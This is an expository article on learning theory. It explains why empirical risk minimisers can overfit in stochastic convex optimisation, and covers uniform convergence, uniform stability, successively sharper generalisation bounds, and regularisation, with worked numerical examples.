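# Uniform stability and the overfitting of empirical risk minimisers in convex learning

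## Learning by minimising the average training loss

Empirical risk minimisation is the most common method of learning from data. The learner chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss on the training examples and expects them to do well on new examples too. Stochastic convex optimisation (SCO) is a mathematical model for studying when this expectation is justified. The learner sees random loss functions, all convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and must find a point with low expected loss. The model is simple enough for complete proofs, but empirical risk minimisation can still fail in it. A point that minimises the average training loss may do badly on fresh data, while other methods do well with the same sample. Much of the theory explaining this difference uses uniform stability, which bounds how much the loss on any test example can change when one training example is replaced.

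### Losses and risks

The learner picks a point w from a set W, by default the ball of radius 1 around the origin in d-dimensional space. The coordinates of w are the parameters of a model. An example z is a random draw from a distribution D that the learner does not know, and f(w, z) is the loss of w on z. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example:

F(w) = E[f(w, z)].

The learner cannot compute F. It has only a sample S of n independent examples z₁, …, zₙ, and from these it can compute the empirical risk:

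F_S(w) = (1/n) · (f(w, z₁) + … + f(w, zₙ)).

Let w* be a point of W with the smallest population risk. The excess risk of w is F(w) − F(w*), and it measures how well the learner has done.

In a one-parameter illustration, w and z are numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is f(w, z) = |w − z|. If z is uniform on that interval, then F(w) = (1 + w²)/2, so w* = 0 and the excess risk of w is w²/2. Suppose n = 2 and the examples are −0.2 and 0.4. The empirical risk is then 0.3 at every point from −0.2 to 0.4, and higher everywhere else.

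A function f is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph: f((1−t)u + tv) ≤ (1−t)f(u) + tf(v) for all u, v and every t between 0 and 1. For the losses in this setting, this is equivalent to every point u having a subgradient, a vector g with f(v) ≥ f(u) + ⟨g, v − u⟩ for all v. Where f has a gradient, g is the gradient. At a kink, f has many subgradients. For example, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |w − z| at w = z. The function is L-Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v. We take L = 1 unless stated otherwise.

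Some results also assume smoothness or strong convexity. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β‖u − v‖ between any points u and v, which rules out kinks. It is λ-strongly convex if the subgradient inequality still holds with (λ/2)‖v − u‖² added to the right-hand side, which rules out straight stretches, whether flat or sloped. The squared loss (w − z)²/4 has both properties, with β = λ = 1/2, while the absolute-value loss has neither.

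In logistic regression, a standard example in *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026), z consists of a vector x of measurements and a yes-or-no answer y, coded 1 or 0. The loss is log(1 + exp⟨w, x⟩) − y⟨w, x⟩, which is convex and smooth, and 1-Lipschitz when ‖x‖ ≤ 1. With more than one parameter it is not strongly convex, because moving w at right angles to x does not change the loss.

Convexity makes the computation manageable. Chewi notes that for functions that are merely Lipschitz, the number of evaluations a deterministic method needs to find a near-minimum can grow exponentially with d. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, and an average of convex functions is convex, so standard methods can minimise F_S. The remaining question, which is statistical, is whether a point that minimises F_S also gives a low value of F.

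### Many minimisers, many rules

An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a rule that takes the sample S and returns a point that minimises F_S. In the two-example sample above, every point from −0.2 to 0.4 minimises F_S. An ERM that returns the right end has excess risk 0.08, one that returns the left end has 0.02, and one that returns the point nearest the origin has none. The term therefore names a family of rules, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues point out in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010). If F_S is strongly convex, the family has only one member, because the midpoint of two distinct minimisers would have a lower value.

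The claim that "ERM learns" could mean that some ERM algorithm learns or that every one does. The question here is whether every one does. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, state the aim that any algorithm following the ERM principle should succeed with as few samples as possible. This standard is demanding, but it suits someone who knows that the training loss has reached its minimum and does not know which minimiser the software found.

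### Splitting the excess risk

For a point w fixed before the data arrive, F_S(w) is an average of n independent terms with mean F(w). If the losses lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

P(|F_S(w) − F(w)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2).

The bound does not depend on the dimension. But it does not apply to the learner's output ŵ because, as *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) explains, ŵ depends on the same observations that enter the average. A search for low training loss tends to end at points where the training average happens to fall below the expectation.

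The generalisation gap, F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ), measures this effect. Adding and subtracting terms connects it to the excess risk:

F(ŵ) − F(w*) = [F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w*)] + [F_S(w*) − F(w*)].

The first bracket is the gap. The second is at most the optimisation error, F_S(ŵ) − min F_S, which is zero for an ERM. The third has mean zero: w* depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so the fixed-point argument applies to it. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, use the same fact to drop this term from their analysis. On average over samples, then,

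expected excess risk ≤ expected generalisation gap + expected optimisation error.

The learner succeeds if both terms on the right are small, but one small term is not enough. In the absolute-value example, a rule that ignores the data and always returns w = 1 has a gap with mean zero, yet its excess risk is 1/2. An ERM has no optimisation error, but its excess risk may still be large.

A small excess risk does not require a small gap either. With the sample −0.2 and 0.4, the rule that returns 0 has no excess risk, because w* = 0, but its gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The third bracket, which is −0.2, cancels the gap. The third bracket shrinks as n grows, but the second can cancel a gap at any sample size. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes an extreme case due to Koren, Livni, Mansour and Sherman, in which the learner makes one pass of stochastic gradient descent, taking a single small step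 for each example. Its expected excess risk falls like 1/√n, but its training loss remains large and the size of its gap stays above a constant. The construction needs a dimension exponentially large in n. For an exact minimiser, the second bracket is never positive, so a large excess risk does imply a large gap, apart from the small third bracket.

### Uniform convergence and the covering argument

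One way to control the gap at ŵ, without knowing which point ŵ will be, is to control it everywhere. Uniform convergence to accuracy ε means that |F_S(w) − F(w)| ≤ ε at every w in W at once. If it holds to accuracy ε/2, then every ERM has excess risk at most ε:

F(ŵ) ≤ F_S(ŵ) + ε/2 ≤ F_S(w*) + ε/2 ≤ F(w*) + ε.

The middle step uses only the fact that ŵ minimises F_S, so it makes no difference how the rule breaks ties.

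The first step in finding how many examples uniform convergence needs is to subtract f(0, z) from each loss, so that every loss is zero at the origin. This doesn't change the minimisers or the excess risk, and because the losses are 1-Lipschitz, they then all lie between −1 and 1. Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* that without the subtraction, no finite sample size would be enough for every distribution that occasionally adds a huge constant to the loss at every w. Such a constant can push the average training loss far from the expected loss while leaving the minimisers unchanged.

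Hoeffding's inequality applies to one point at a time, but W has infinitely many, so the covering argument replaces W with a finite net. To build the net, we pick points of W that are more than ε/4 apart until no further point fits. Every w in W is then within ε/4 of a net point. The balls of radius ε/8 around the net points do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/8. Comparing volumes shows that the net has at most (1 + 8/ε)^d points.

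At each net point, the chance that F_S and F differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). Adding these chances over the whole net gives a total of at most δ as soon as

n ≥ (8/ε²) · (d ln(1 + 8/ε) + ln(2/δ)).

Any other w has a net point u within ε/4 of it. Moving from w to u changes F and F_S by at most ε/4 each, and F(u) and F_S(u) differ by at most ε/2, so F(w) and F_S(w) differ by at most ε.

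The size of the net is exponential in d, but the bound depends on its logarithm, which is linear in d. For 1,000 parameters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/2, the formula requires about 3.5 million examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, states the bound as d/ε² times a logarithmic factor, and Cheng and colleagues remove that factor by combining nets at many scales.

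The argument never uses convexity, and without convexity a more sophisticated method would not help. For general 1-Lipschitz losses on the ball, Cheng and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs on the order of d/ε² examples in the worst case. In their proof, they hide one slightly lower dip among exponentially many candidate locations, and the learner has to identify it from noisy observations.

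Convex losses can be learned from far fewer examples. Known algorithms reach excess risk ε with about 1/ε² examples, whatever the dimension. Two such algorithms are minimising F_S plus a multiple of ‖w‖², and a single pass of stochastic gradient descent. No method can improve on 1/ε² in general, even with one parameter. Suppose the loss is −kw, where k is +1 or −1 according to the toss of a slightly biased coin. The best w is then whichever of 1 and −1 the coin favours, and detecting a bias of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

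### The contrast with classification

ERM needs at least as many examples as the best algorithm, and uniform convergence is enough for it to work. In SCO, it therefore needs between 1/ε² and d/ε² examples, up to constants. With d = 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, those bounds are 100 and 100,000.

In binary classification, the choice among minimisers hardly matters. A hypothesis there labels each input 0 or 1, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of a class of hypotheses is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, uniform convergence holds and every ERM learns. If it is infinite, no rule learns across all distributions. This equivalence is usually called the fundamental theorem of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, as in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026). An ERM has excess risk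 of order at most √(VC/n), according to *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2017), and Burla and Livni (2026) note in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that ERMs are optimal in the PAC setting up to logarithmic factors.

For a long time it was plausible that the same equivalence held for learning in general, apart from some artificial exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the kind that the statistician Vladimir Vapnik had in mind. Suppose we take any problem too complex to learn and add one hypothesis whose loss is lower than that of all the others on every example. ERM then always picks the added hypothesis and learns, although uniform convergence still fails for the rest. This cannot happen in classification, because a very rich class contains many hypotheses with no errors on the training set, and no added hypothesis can have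 a lower loss than theirs. Vapnik tightened the definition of successful learning to exclude such cases, which made the success of ERM equivalent to uniform convergence again.

This does not hold for SCO. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed convex problems with no such dominating point that some algorithms can solve but ERM cannot. When a convex loss depends on w only through a linear prediction ⟨w, x⟩, as in logistic regression, uniform convergence holds at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. ERM can fail when the loss depends on w in more complex ways.

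However, the construction used a dimension d exponentially large in the number of examples. It therefore showed only that ERM needs on the order of log d examples to reach a constant accuracy, far below the covering argument's upper bound, which is linear in d. In 2016, Feldman studied how many examples ERM needs for a given convex set and family of convex losses on it. This is the smallest n such that, for every distribution over those losses, any algorithm that minimises F_S returns a point with excess risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

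## What uniform stability guarantees

Uniform convergence covers every minimiser at once, but its bound grows with the dimension. When we know which algorithm is running, we can instead study how much its output depends on each training example, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension or the size of W. Rogers, Wagner and Devroye used this idea in the 1970s for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the closest training examples. Such rules can fit any labelling, so VC theory gives no guarantee for them. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) turned the idea into a general method and defined uniform stability.

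An algorithm A takes a sample S and returns a point A(S) of W. It is γ-uniformly stable if

|f(A(S), z) − f(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

for every test example z and every two samples S and S′ of size n that differ in one example. The condition covers the worst case: it includes samples and test examples that almost never occur, and the distribution D plays no part in it. Bousquet and Elisseeff delete an example instead of replacing it. If a deletion changes the loss by at most β, then a replacement changes it by at most 2β, because we can delete the old example and then add the new one.

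For the squared loss (w − z)²/4 on the interval from −1 to 1, the empirical risk minimiser is the sample mean. Replacing one example moves the mean by at most 2/n, and the loss is 1-Lipschitz, so this rule is uniformly stable with γ = 2/n.

A randomised algorithm can be uniformly stable for each fixed choice of its random bits, or only on average over them. Stability on average is easier to achieve, but it bounds only the average generalisation gap over those bits.

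### Exchanging a training example with a fresh one

If A is γ-uniformly stable, its expected generalisation gap lies between −γ and γ. The proof uses an extra example z′, drawn from D independently of S, and writes S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

Since A(S) does not depend on z′, the expected loss on z′ is the expected population risk:

E[F(A(S))] = E[f(A(S), z′)].

The empirical risk is an average of the terms f(A(S), zᵢ), in which the test example is also a training example. Both zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from D, so exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and the test example zᵢ into z′:

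E[f(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].

Averaging this over i and subtracting it from the first equation gives

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[f(A(S), z′) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].

The samples S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ differ in one example, so each difference on the right is at most γ in absolute value, and so is their average.

In the sample-mean example, with z uniform between −1 and 1, a direct calculation gives an expected gap of exactly 1/(6n), which is within the bound of 2/n. Together with the earlier split of the excess risk, the result gives

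expected excess risk ≤ γ + expected optimisation error.

### From the average sample to a single one

The gap can be large on the learner's actual sample even when its mean is near zero, because large positive and negative gaps can cancel. A stronger guarantee would keep the gap below a small bound with probability at least 1 − δ, and that bound would grow slowly as δ shrinks. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that people often train with several settings and keep the result with the lowest training loss. With 1,000 settings, a total failure chance of 1% requires δ = 0.00001 for each. Compared with its value at δ = 0.01, a bound proportional to log(1/δ) is then 2.5 times as large, and one proportional to 1/δ is 1,000 times as large.

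For the high-probability bounds, suppose that the losses lie between 0 and L, where L no longer denotes the Lipschitz constant. Bousquet and Elisseeff apply McDiarmid's inequality. By this inequality, if a function of n independent inputs changes by at most c when any one input changes, it exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

Here the function is the gap, and the inputs are the training examples. Replacing one example changes F(A(S)) by at most γ. In F_S(A(S)), the losses on the other n − 1 examples change by at most γ each, and the term for the replaced example changes by at most L. The average therefore changes by at most γ + L/n, and the gap by at most c = 2γ + L/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

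gap ≤ γ + (2γ√n + L/√n) · √(ln(1/δ)/2).

The term with L/√n is ordinary sampling error, which is present even for a point fixed in advance. The stability term is of order γ√n, which is larger than the bound on the mean by a factor of √n. When γ is about 1/n, both terms are of order 1/√n, so the extra factor does not worsen the overall rate. But when γ = 1/√n, the stability term does not shrink as n grows. That case is important in convex learning because regularised minimisers and gradient descent reach their best expected loss with γ of order 1/√n, as Feldman and Vondrák (2018) note in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

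### Removing the factor √n

McDiarmid's inequality allows for the case where all n examples push the gap in the same direction. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shows how loose this makes the bound by writing the gap as an average of n terms, one for each example. To form the term gᵢ, we train with a random replacement for zᵢ, subtract the loss on zᵢ from the population risk of the output, and average over the replacement. The average of the gᵢ differs from the gap by at most 2γ.

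Since zᵢ is a fresh example for this output, gᵢ has mean zero whatever the other examples are. Changing another example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ. Together these imply that |E[gᵢgⱼ]| ≤ 4γ² for i ≠ j, so the terms are nearly uncorrelated when γ is small. The 2002 argument does not use this, and it would give the same bound even if the parts of the gᵢ that depend on the other examples were identical.

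Squaring the average of the gᵢ gives n² products, divided by n². The n squares have means of at most L², and the other products have means of at most 4γ², so the total is at most 4γ² + L²/n. After allowing for the difference of 2γ, we get

E[gap²] ≤ 16γ² + 2L²/n.

Feldman and Vondrák proved this bound in 2018 for L = 1. It implies that the gap is typically at most about γ + L/√n. Chebyshev's inequality turns the bound into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but adds a factor of √(1/δ), which is large when δ is small.

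The same paper obtains a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ with a technique from differential privacy, the study of computations whose output depends little on any single record. The proof analyses m runs of the algorithm, each on an independent sample. If each run had a gap above some level with probability 1/m, the largest of the m gaps would exceed that level with a probability that stays above a positive constant however large m is. It is therefore enough to bound the mean of the largest gap. A randomised selector picks one of the runs, with a probability that grows exponentially with that run's gap. Replacing one example barely changes these probabilities, so the m runs and the selection together form a stable procedure, and its expected gap is small.

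A selector that favours large gaps more strongly comes closer to the maximum but is less stable. Balancing the two errors produces a square root. For L = 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ 8 · √((2γ + 1/n) · ln(8/δ)).

The stability term is now of order √γ, which tends to zero whenever γ does.

### From √γ to γ with logarithmic factors

In 2019, Feldman and Vondrák reduced the problem to smaller versions of itself. One step divides the sample into blocks of size k. With the examples outside a block held fixed, the average over the block behaves like the gap for a sample of size k with the same γ. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a bound of about γ√k + 1/√k instead of γ√n + 1/√n. Choosing k = 1/γ already recovers the √γ bound from the previous year.

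The other step reduces the range of the loss. For a fixed test example, the output's loss varies with the sample, but by McDiarmid's inequality it usually stays within about γ√k of its mean. Subtracting this mean and clipping the remainder to that range causes only a small error. The smaller range makes it worthwhile to divide the sample again.

Clipping can shift the average loss, and simply subtracting the shift could double γ in every round. Feldman and Vondrák avoid this by letting the clipping range move with the sample. After about log n rounds, they obtain a stability term of order γ log(n) log(n/δ), or γ log² n for fixed δ.

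Bousquet and colleagues replaced the repeated clipping with a shorter argument about moments. The p-th moment norm of a random quantity X is (E|X|^p)^(1/p). A bound on this norm for every p gives a tail bound through Markov's inequality, with p set to about log(1/δ).

They group the examples into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to n. At each level they average gᵢ over the other examples in its block, and then add up the changes from one level to the next. For blocks of size k, the change in a single gᵢ is of order γ√(pk). Once the examples outside the block are fixed, the k changes in it are independent with mean zero, so their sum is about √(pk) times as large as one of them, or of order pkγ. There are n/k blocks, so each level contributes about pnγ, whatever its block size. Adding up the log₂ n levels and dividing by n gives a stability term of order γ log(n) log(1/δ).

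The paper also constructs functions that have the same centring and sensitivity properties as the gᵢ and whose sum has a p-th moment norm of order at least pnγ. A proof that uses only these properties could therefore improve the bound by at most the log n factor, and Bousquet and colleagues asked whether that factor could be removed.

### The bound without log n

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen showed in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (August 2026) that it is. Their proof treats all the examples at once instead of level by level. They split each gᵢ into a part that depends only on zᵢ and an interaction part hᵢ, which has mean zero given zᵢ and also given all the other examples. The parts that depend only on zᵢ are independent and produce the usual sampling error, so the difficulty lies in the sum of the hᵢ.

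They first solve the case in which every example is a fair coin toss, +1 or −1. A bound on the mean of exp(t|Σhᵢ|), with t of order 1/(nγ), is enough. The proof reduces this mainly to bounding the mean of a product

(1 + x₁a₁(x)) · … · (1 + xₙaₙ(x)),

where x is the vector of tosses and each aᵢ is a small function of the tosses other than xᵢ. This mean equals the expected number N of fixed points of a certain random map from the 2ⁿ possible vectors to themselves. The map sets coordinate i of its output to +1 if a random threshold is at most aᵢ(x), and to −1 otherwise, using the same n thresholds for every x.

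If x and y are both fixed points, the threshold must lie between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y) for every coordinate i in which they differ. These intervals are narrow because the aᵢ change little from one vector to another, so the map rarely has many fixed points. Counting pairs of fixed points gives E[N(N − 1)] ≤ K · E[N] for a constant K below 2. Every whole number N satisfies N ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)/2, so E[N] ≤ 2/(2 − K), which does not depend on n.

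To pass from coin tosses to arbitrary examples, the proof draws two candidates for each place in the sample and tosses a coin to choose between them. With the candidates fixed, only the tosses are random, and the first case applies, apart from a small correction. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

|gap| ≤ γ log(1/δ) + L · √(log(1/δ)/n).

Suppose that γ = 1/√n, n = 10,000 and L = 1, so that γ = 0.01. At fixed confidence and without constants, the sampling term is 0.01 in every bound. The stability terms are:

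| Proof | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√n | 1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √γ | 0.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log² n | 0.85 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ log n | 0.09 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ | 0.01 |

The logarithmic factor matters at this sample size because, with γ = 1/√n, the γ log² n term is smaller than the √γ term only when n exceeds about 200 billion.

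The constants matter too. For δ = 0.05, the explicit form of the 2026 bound gives 4.6 in this example, and the explicit bounds from 2002 and 2018 both give about 2.5. All three are useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. The second-moment bound with Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.19, but it is weaker than the 2026 bound when δ is very small. With a hundred million examples, γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.000001, it gives 0.42, while the 2026 bound gives 0.14.

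Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also sharpen the sampling term in *Algorithmic Stability I*. They replace L with the standard deviation of the learned point's loss on a fresh example, and add a smaller term of order L log(1/δ)/n. Since the loss lies between 0 and L, its variance is at most L times the population risk, so the sampling term is smaller when the learned point has a low population risk.

### A learner that attains the bound

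In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) constructed stable algorithms with a generalisation gap of order γ + L/√n with constant probability. It remained open whether a stable learner with bounded loss could have a gap of γ log(1/δ) with probability δ.

The obvious construction fails. Suppose that each example contains a fair coin toss with value ±1, and let T be the sum of the n tosses in the sample. A learner that lowers the loss by γT on examples with toss +1, and raises it by γT on those with toss −1, has a gap of γT²/n. With probability about e^(−p), T is of order √(np), and the gap is then of the required order γp. But the loss has to change by γ√(np), which exceeds L once p is above L²/(γ²n). The construction therefore works only for smaller p, where the sampling term L√(p/n) is larger than γp.

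In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) avoids this by using a great many tosses, or features, in each example. A feature's score is the sum of its n tosses in the sample. The construction depends on scores of about n/4 or more, which means that at least five eighths of the tosses are +1. The probability that any given feature scores this high is exponentially small in n, but with exponentially many features, the chance that at least one does can be far larger. Dewasurendra chooses the number of features so that this chance is about e^(−p/2).

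The learner gives a feature no weight until its score comes close to this threshold. The weight then rises by γ/2 per unit of score, up to a cap proportional to γp. Replacing one training example changes a score by at most 2, and therefore a weight by at most γ. The loss depends on the weights through the largest weighted toss, with a matching term that makes the positive and negative sides symmetric. A maximum changes by no more than the largest change in its entries, so adding features does not make the learner less stable.

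When one feature reaches the threshold, the learner lowers the loss on examples where that feature's toss is +1 and raises it where the toss is −1. Most of that feature's tosses in the training sample are +1, so the empirical risk falls by an amount proportional to γp. On fresh examples the tosses are fair, so the population risk stays at L/2. The loss changes by only about γp, not by γ√(np), so it stays within its bounds until γp is of order L.

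One ramp handles one value of p. Dewasurendra combines groups of features whose caps grow by a factor of four from group to group, and adds two components that supply the gap at moderate confidence and the ordinary sampling error. For a single learner and every p from 1 to a constant multiple of n, the gap is then at least a constant times

min{L, γp + L√(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p). Setting p = log(1/δ) matches the upper bound. No analysis that uses only γ and the bound on the loss can therefore improve on the 2026 bound by more than a constant factor.

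The learner is artificial, and this construction needs at least e^(n/64) features. Dewasurendra does not claim that every such example needs a dimension exponential in n, and notes that convexity or a fixed low dimension may give smaller tails.

### Fit, and small gaps without stability

Uniform stability bounds the gap, not how well the learned point fits. A rule that ignores the data, such as the earlier one that always returns 1, has γ = 0 however badly it fits. We can make any rule stable by multiplying its output by a small number c between 0 and 1, though it may then fit worse. If the original outputs lie in the unit ball, the scaled outputs are at most 2c apart, so γ is at most 2c for 1-Lipschitz losses. With c = 1/√n, the scaled rule has the stability that the worked example assumes, up to a factor of 2, but it always returns a point close to the origin, wherever the best point is.

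Making γ much smaller than L/√n does not improve the high-probability bound on the gap either, because the sampling error remains. The excess risk can be smaller than the gap, because part of the sampling error at the learned point cancels against the error at w*. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) uses this cancellation to prove high-probability excess risk bounds of order (log n)/n, under a condition that bounds the variance of the excess loss in terms of its mean. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen) removes the log n from this bound as well.

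Stability is sufficient for a small gap, but not necessary. For the 0–1 loss of binary classification, Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that γ can only be 0 or 1, because a change of prediction changes the loss by 1. Every deterministic algorithm whose classifier depends on the data therefore has γ = 1. Yet if the algorithm chooses from a class of finite VC dimension, uniform convergence still makes the gap small, given enough examples.

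An empirical risk minimiser can also be unstable without overfitting when the loss is convex. For the loss |w − z|, with z between −1 and 1 and an odd number n of examples, the only empirical risk minimiser is the sample median. Suppose that (n + 1)/2 of the examples are −1 and the others are 1. The median is −1, but replacing one −1 with 1 moves it to 1, and the loss at z = 1 falls from 2 to 0. So γ = 2, the largest value possible for this loss. But the problem has only one parameter, so by the covering argument the median has a small gap on large samples, with high probability.

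## Which minimisers are stable and which are not

The sample median can jump from one end of the interval to the other because the training loss between the two ends is almost flat. When z is 1 or −1, the loss |w − z| equals 1 − zw for every w from −1 to 1. Dropping the constant and replacing z with −z gives the simpler linear loss f(w, z) = zw.

Let z̄ be the mean of the n examples, with n odd. The empirical risk is z̄w, so its only minimiser is −1 if z̄ is positive and 1 if z̄ is negative. If 51 of 101 examples are 1 and the other 50 are −1, the empirical risk has slope 1/101 and its minimiser is −1. Changing a single 1 to −1 reverses the slope and moves the minimiser to 1, so γ = 2, as for the median.

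The generalisation gap is still small. If μ is the mean of z under D, then F(w) = μw, and the gap is (μ − z̄)ŵ. Its size is at most |z̄ − μ|, whose mean is at most 1/√n. An ERM has no optimisation error, so its expected excess risk is also at most 1/√n.

By the exchange argument, the expected gap equals the average change in loss when a fresh example replaces a training example. The largest such change is γ, which can therefore be much larger than the gap, so a large γ allows overfitting but does not cause it. For example, if z is a fair coin toss and n = 101, about 16% of samples split 51 to 50 in either direction. In such a sample, replacing one toss with a fresh one reverses the majority about a quarter of the time. The minimiser therefore jumps in about 4% of replacements, and each jump changes the loss on the fresh example by 2, which gives an expected gap of about 0.08.

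### How curvature limits the movement

Suppose now that F_S is λ-strongly convex for every sample and that the losses are L-Lipschitz. Let S and S′ differ in one example, which is z in S and z′ in S′. Let u be the minimiser of F_S and v the minimiser of F_S′. Strong convexity makes each function rise at least quadratically away from its minimiser:

F_S(v) ≥ F_S(u) + (λ/2)‖u − v‖²,

F_S′(u) ≥ F_S′(v) + (λ/2)‖u − v‖².

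Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

λ‖u − v‖² ≤ [F_S(v) − F_S′(v)] − [F_S(u) − F_S′(u)].

The n − 1 examples that S and S′ share cancel on the right, which leaves

(1/n) · ([f(v, z) − f(u, z)] + [f(u, z′) − f(v, z′)]).

Each square bracket is at most L‖u − v‖, so the whole expression is at most 2L‖u − v‖/n. Dividing by λ‖u − v‖ bounds the distance between the minimisers, and the Lipschitz condition turns this into a bound on the loss:

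‖u − v‖ ≤ 2L/(λn), and therefore γ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use only the first of the two inequalities and obtain the bound 4L²/(λn). For the squared loss (w − z)²/4, where L = 1 and λ = 1/2, the sharper bound is 4/n, twice the 2/n we found directly for the sample mean.

Neither bound contains the dimension. Since the minimiser has no optimisation error, its expected excess risk is at most 2L²/(λn), which falls as 1/n for fixed λ. If λ is only about 1/n, the bound no longer shrinks with n, so it gives no useful guarantee for objectives that weakly curved.

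### Adding curvature to the objective

Many convex losses are not strongly convex, but the learner can add the missing curvature. Regularised minimisation returns the point ŵ_λ that minimises

F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty is λ-strongly convex. It is also the same for S and S′, so it cancels in the calculation above along with the shared examples. The original loss therefore changes by at most 2L²/(λn), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f alone.

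The penalty also pulls the solution away from the minimisers of F_S. On the unit ball, comparing ŵ_λ with w* gives

F_S(ŵ_λ) ≤ F_S(w*) + (λ/2)‖w*‖² ≤ F_S(w*) + λ/2.

The mean of F_S(w*) is F(w*). Taking expectations and adding the stability bound for L = 1, we get

expected excess risk ≤ λ/2 + 2/(λn).

A larger λ makes the solution more stable but a worse fit to the data. The bound is smallest at λ = 2/√n, where its two terms are equal and sum to 2/√n.

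With 400 examples, the regularised learner's expected excess risk is at most 0.1, so by Markov's inequality its excess risk is at most 0.2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds in any dimension, whereas the covering argument needed about 3.5 million examples for the same guarantee with 1,000 parameters.

The regularised solution need not be an ERM for the original problem, but its training loss is within λ/2 of the minimum. This follows from replacing w* in the comparison with a minimiser of F_S. With λ = 2/√n, the regularised solution is therefore an ε-minimiser with ε = 1/√n. Every exact minimiser is also an ε-minimiser, and exact minimisers can have high population risk. A training loss within 1/√n of the minimum therefore does not guarantee a low population risk, although some points with such a training loss have one.

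In the linear example, the regularised solution is −z̄/λ, or the nearer end of the interval if that value falls outside it. Replacing one example changes z̄ by at most 2/n, so the solution and the loss change by at most 2/(λn). This equals the general bound with L = 1, so that bound cannot be improved. For n = 101 and λ = 2/√n, or about 0.2, changing the split from 51–50 to 50–51 moves the solution from about −0.05 to 0.05, compared with −1 to 1 without the penalty.

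### Why the penalty is not just a smaller ball

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a common explanation of regularisation, that it confines the search to a small set on which uniform convergence holds, does not account for its success in stochastic convex optimisation. The explanation does fit support vector machines and the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates (the ℓ₁ norm).

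In their example, the learner is looking for an unknown point x in the d-dimensional unit ball. Each training example shows a random selection of x's coordinates, each included with probability 1/2. The loss is the distance between the learner's guess w and x, measured only over the coordinates shown. If d is larger than 2ⁿ, where n is the number of training examples, then with probability above 0.63 at least one coordinate appears in none of them.

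Suppose that x = 0 and the learner moves a distance t from the origin along a coordinate it has never seen. The empirical risk stays at zero, while the population risk rises to t/2. Uniform convergence therefore fails even on a small ball of radius r, and an ERM confined to that ball can have excess risk r/2, so r would have to tend to zero to make this small. But if x is the unit vector along the first coordinate, every point of the ball has excess risk of at least (1 − r)/2, so r would have to tend to 1, and no radius chosen in advance keeps the excess risk small in both cases.

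The minimiser of the penalised objective is x both when x = 0 and when x is the unit vector, provided in the second case that λ is smaller than the fraction of examples that show the first coordinate. This condition holds on most large samples, because the fraction is close to 1/2 and λ = 2/√n tends to zero.

The penalty does not restore uniform convergence, because adding the same term to F_S and F leaves their difference unchanged. They can still differ by t/2 at a distance t from the best point. The penalised problem is strongly convex, so its minimiser is stable, and this stability alone guarantees that it learns.

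### Stability as the condition for learning

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also characterise learnability in terms of stability in a much wider setting, where W can be any set of hypotheses and the loss any function with values between −B and B. A problem is learnable if some rule's expected excess risk tends to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution.

Uniform stability is too strict for this purpose, because under the 0–1 loss a deterministic rule has γ < 1 only if it ignores the sample. In an example from Kutin and Niyogi, the hypothesis w and each data point z are either 0 or 1, and the loss is |w − z|. Choosing the more common value in the sample learns this problem, but a constant rule does not.

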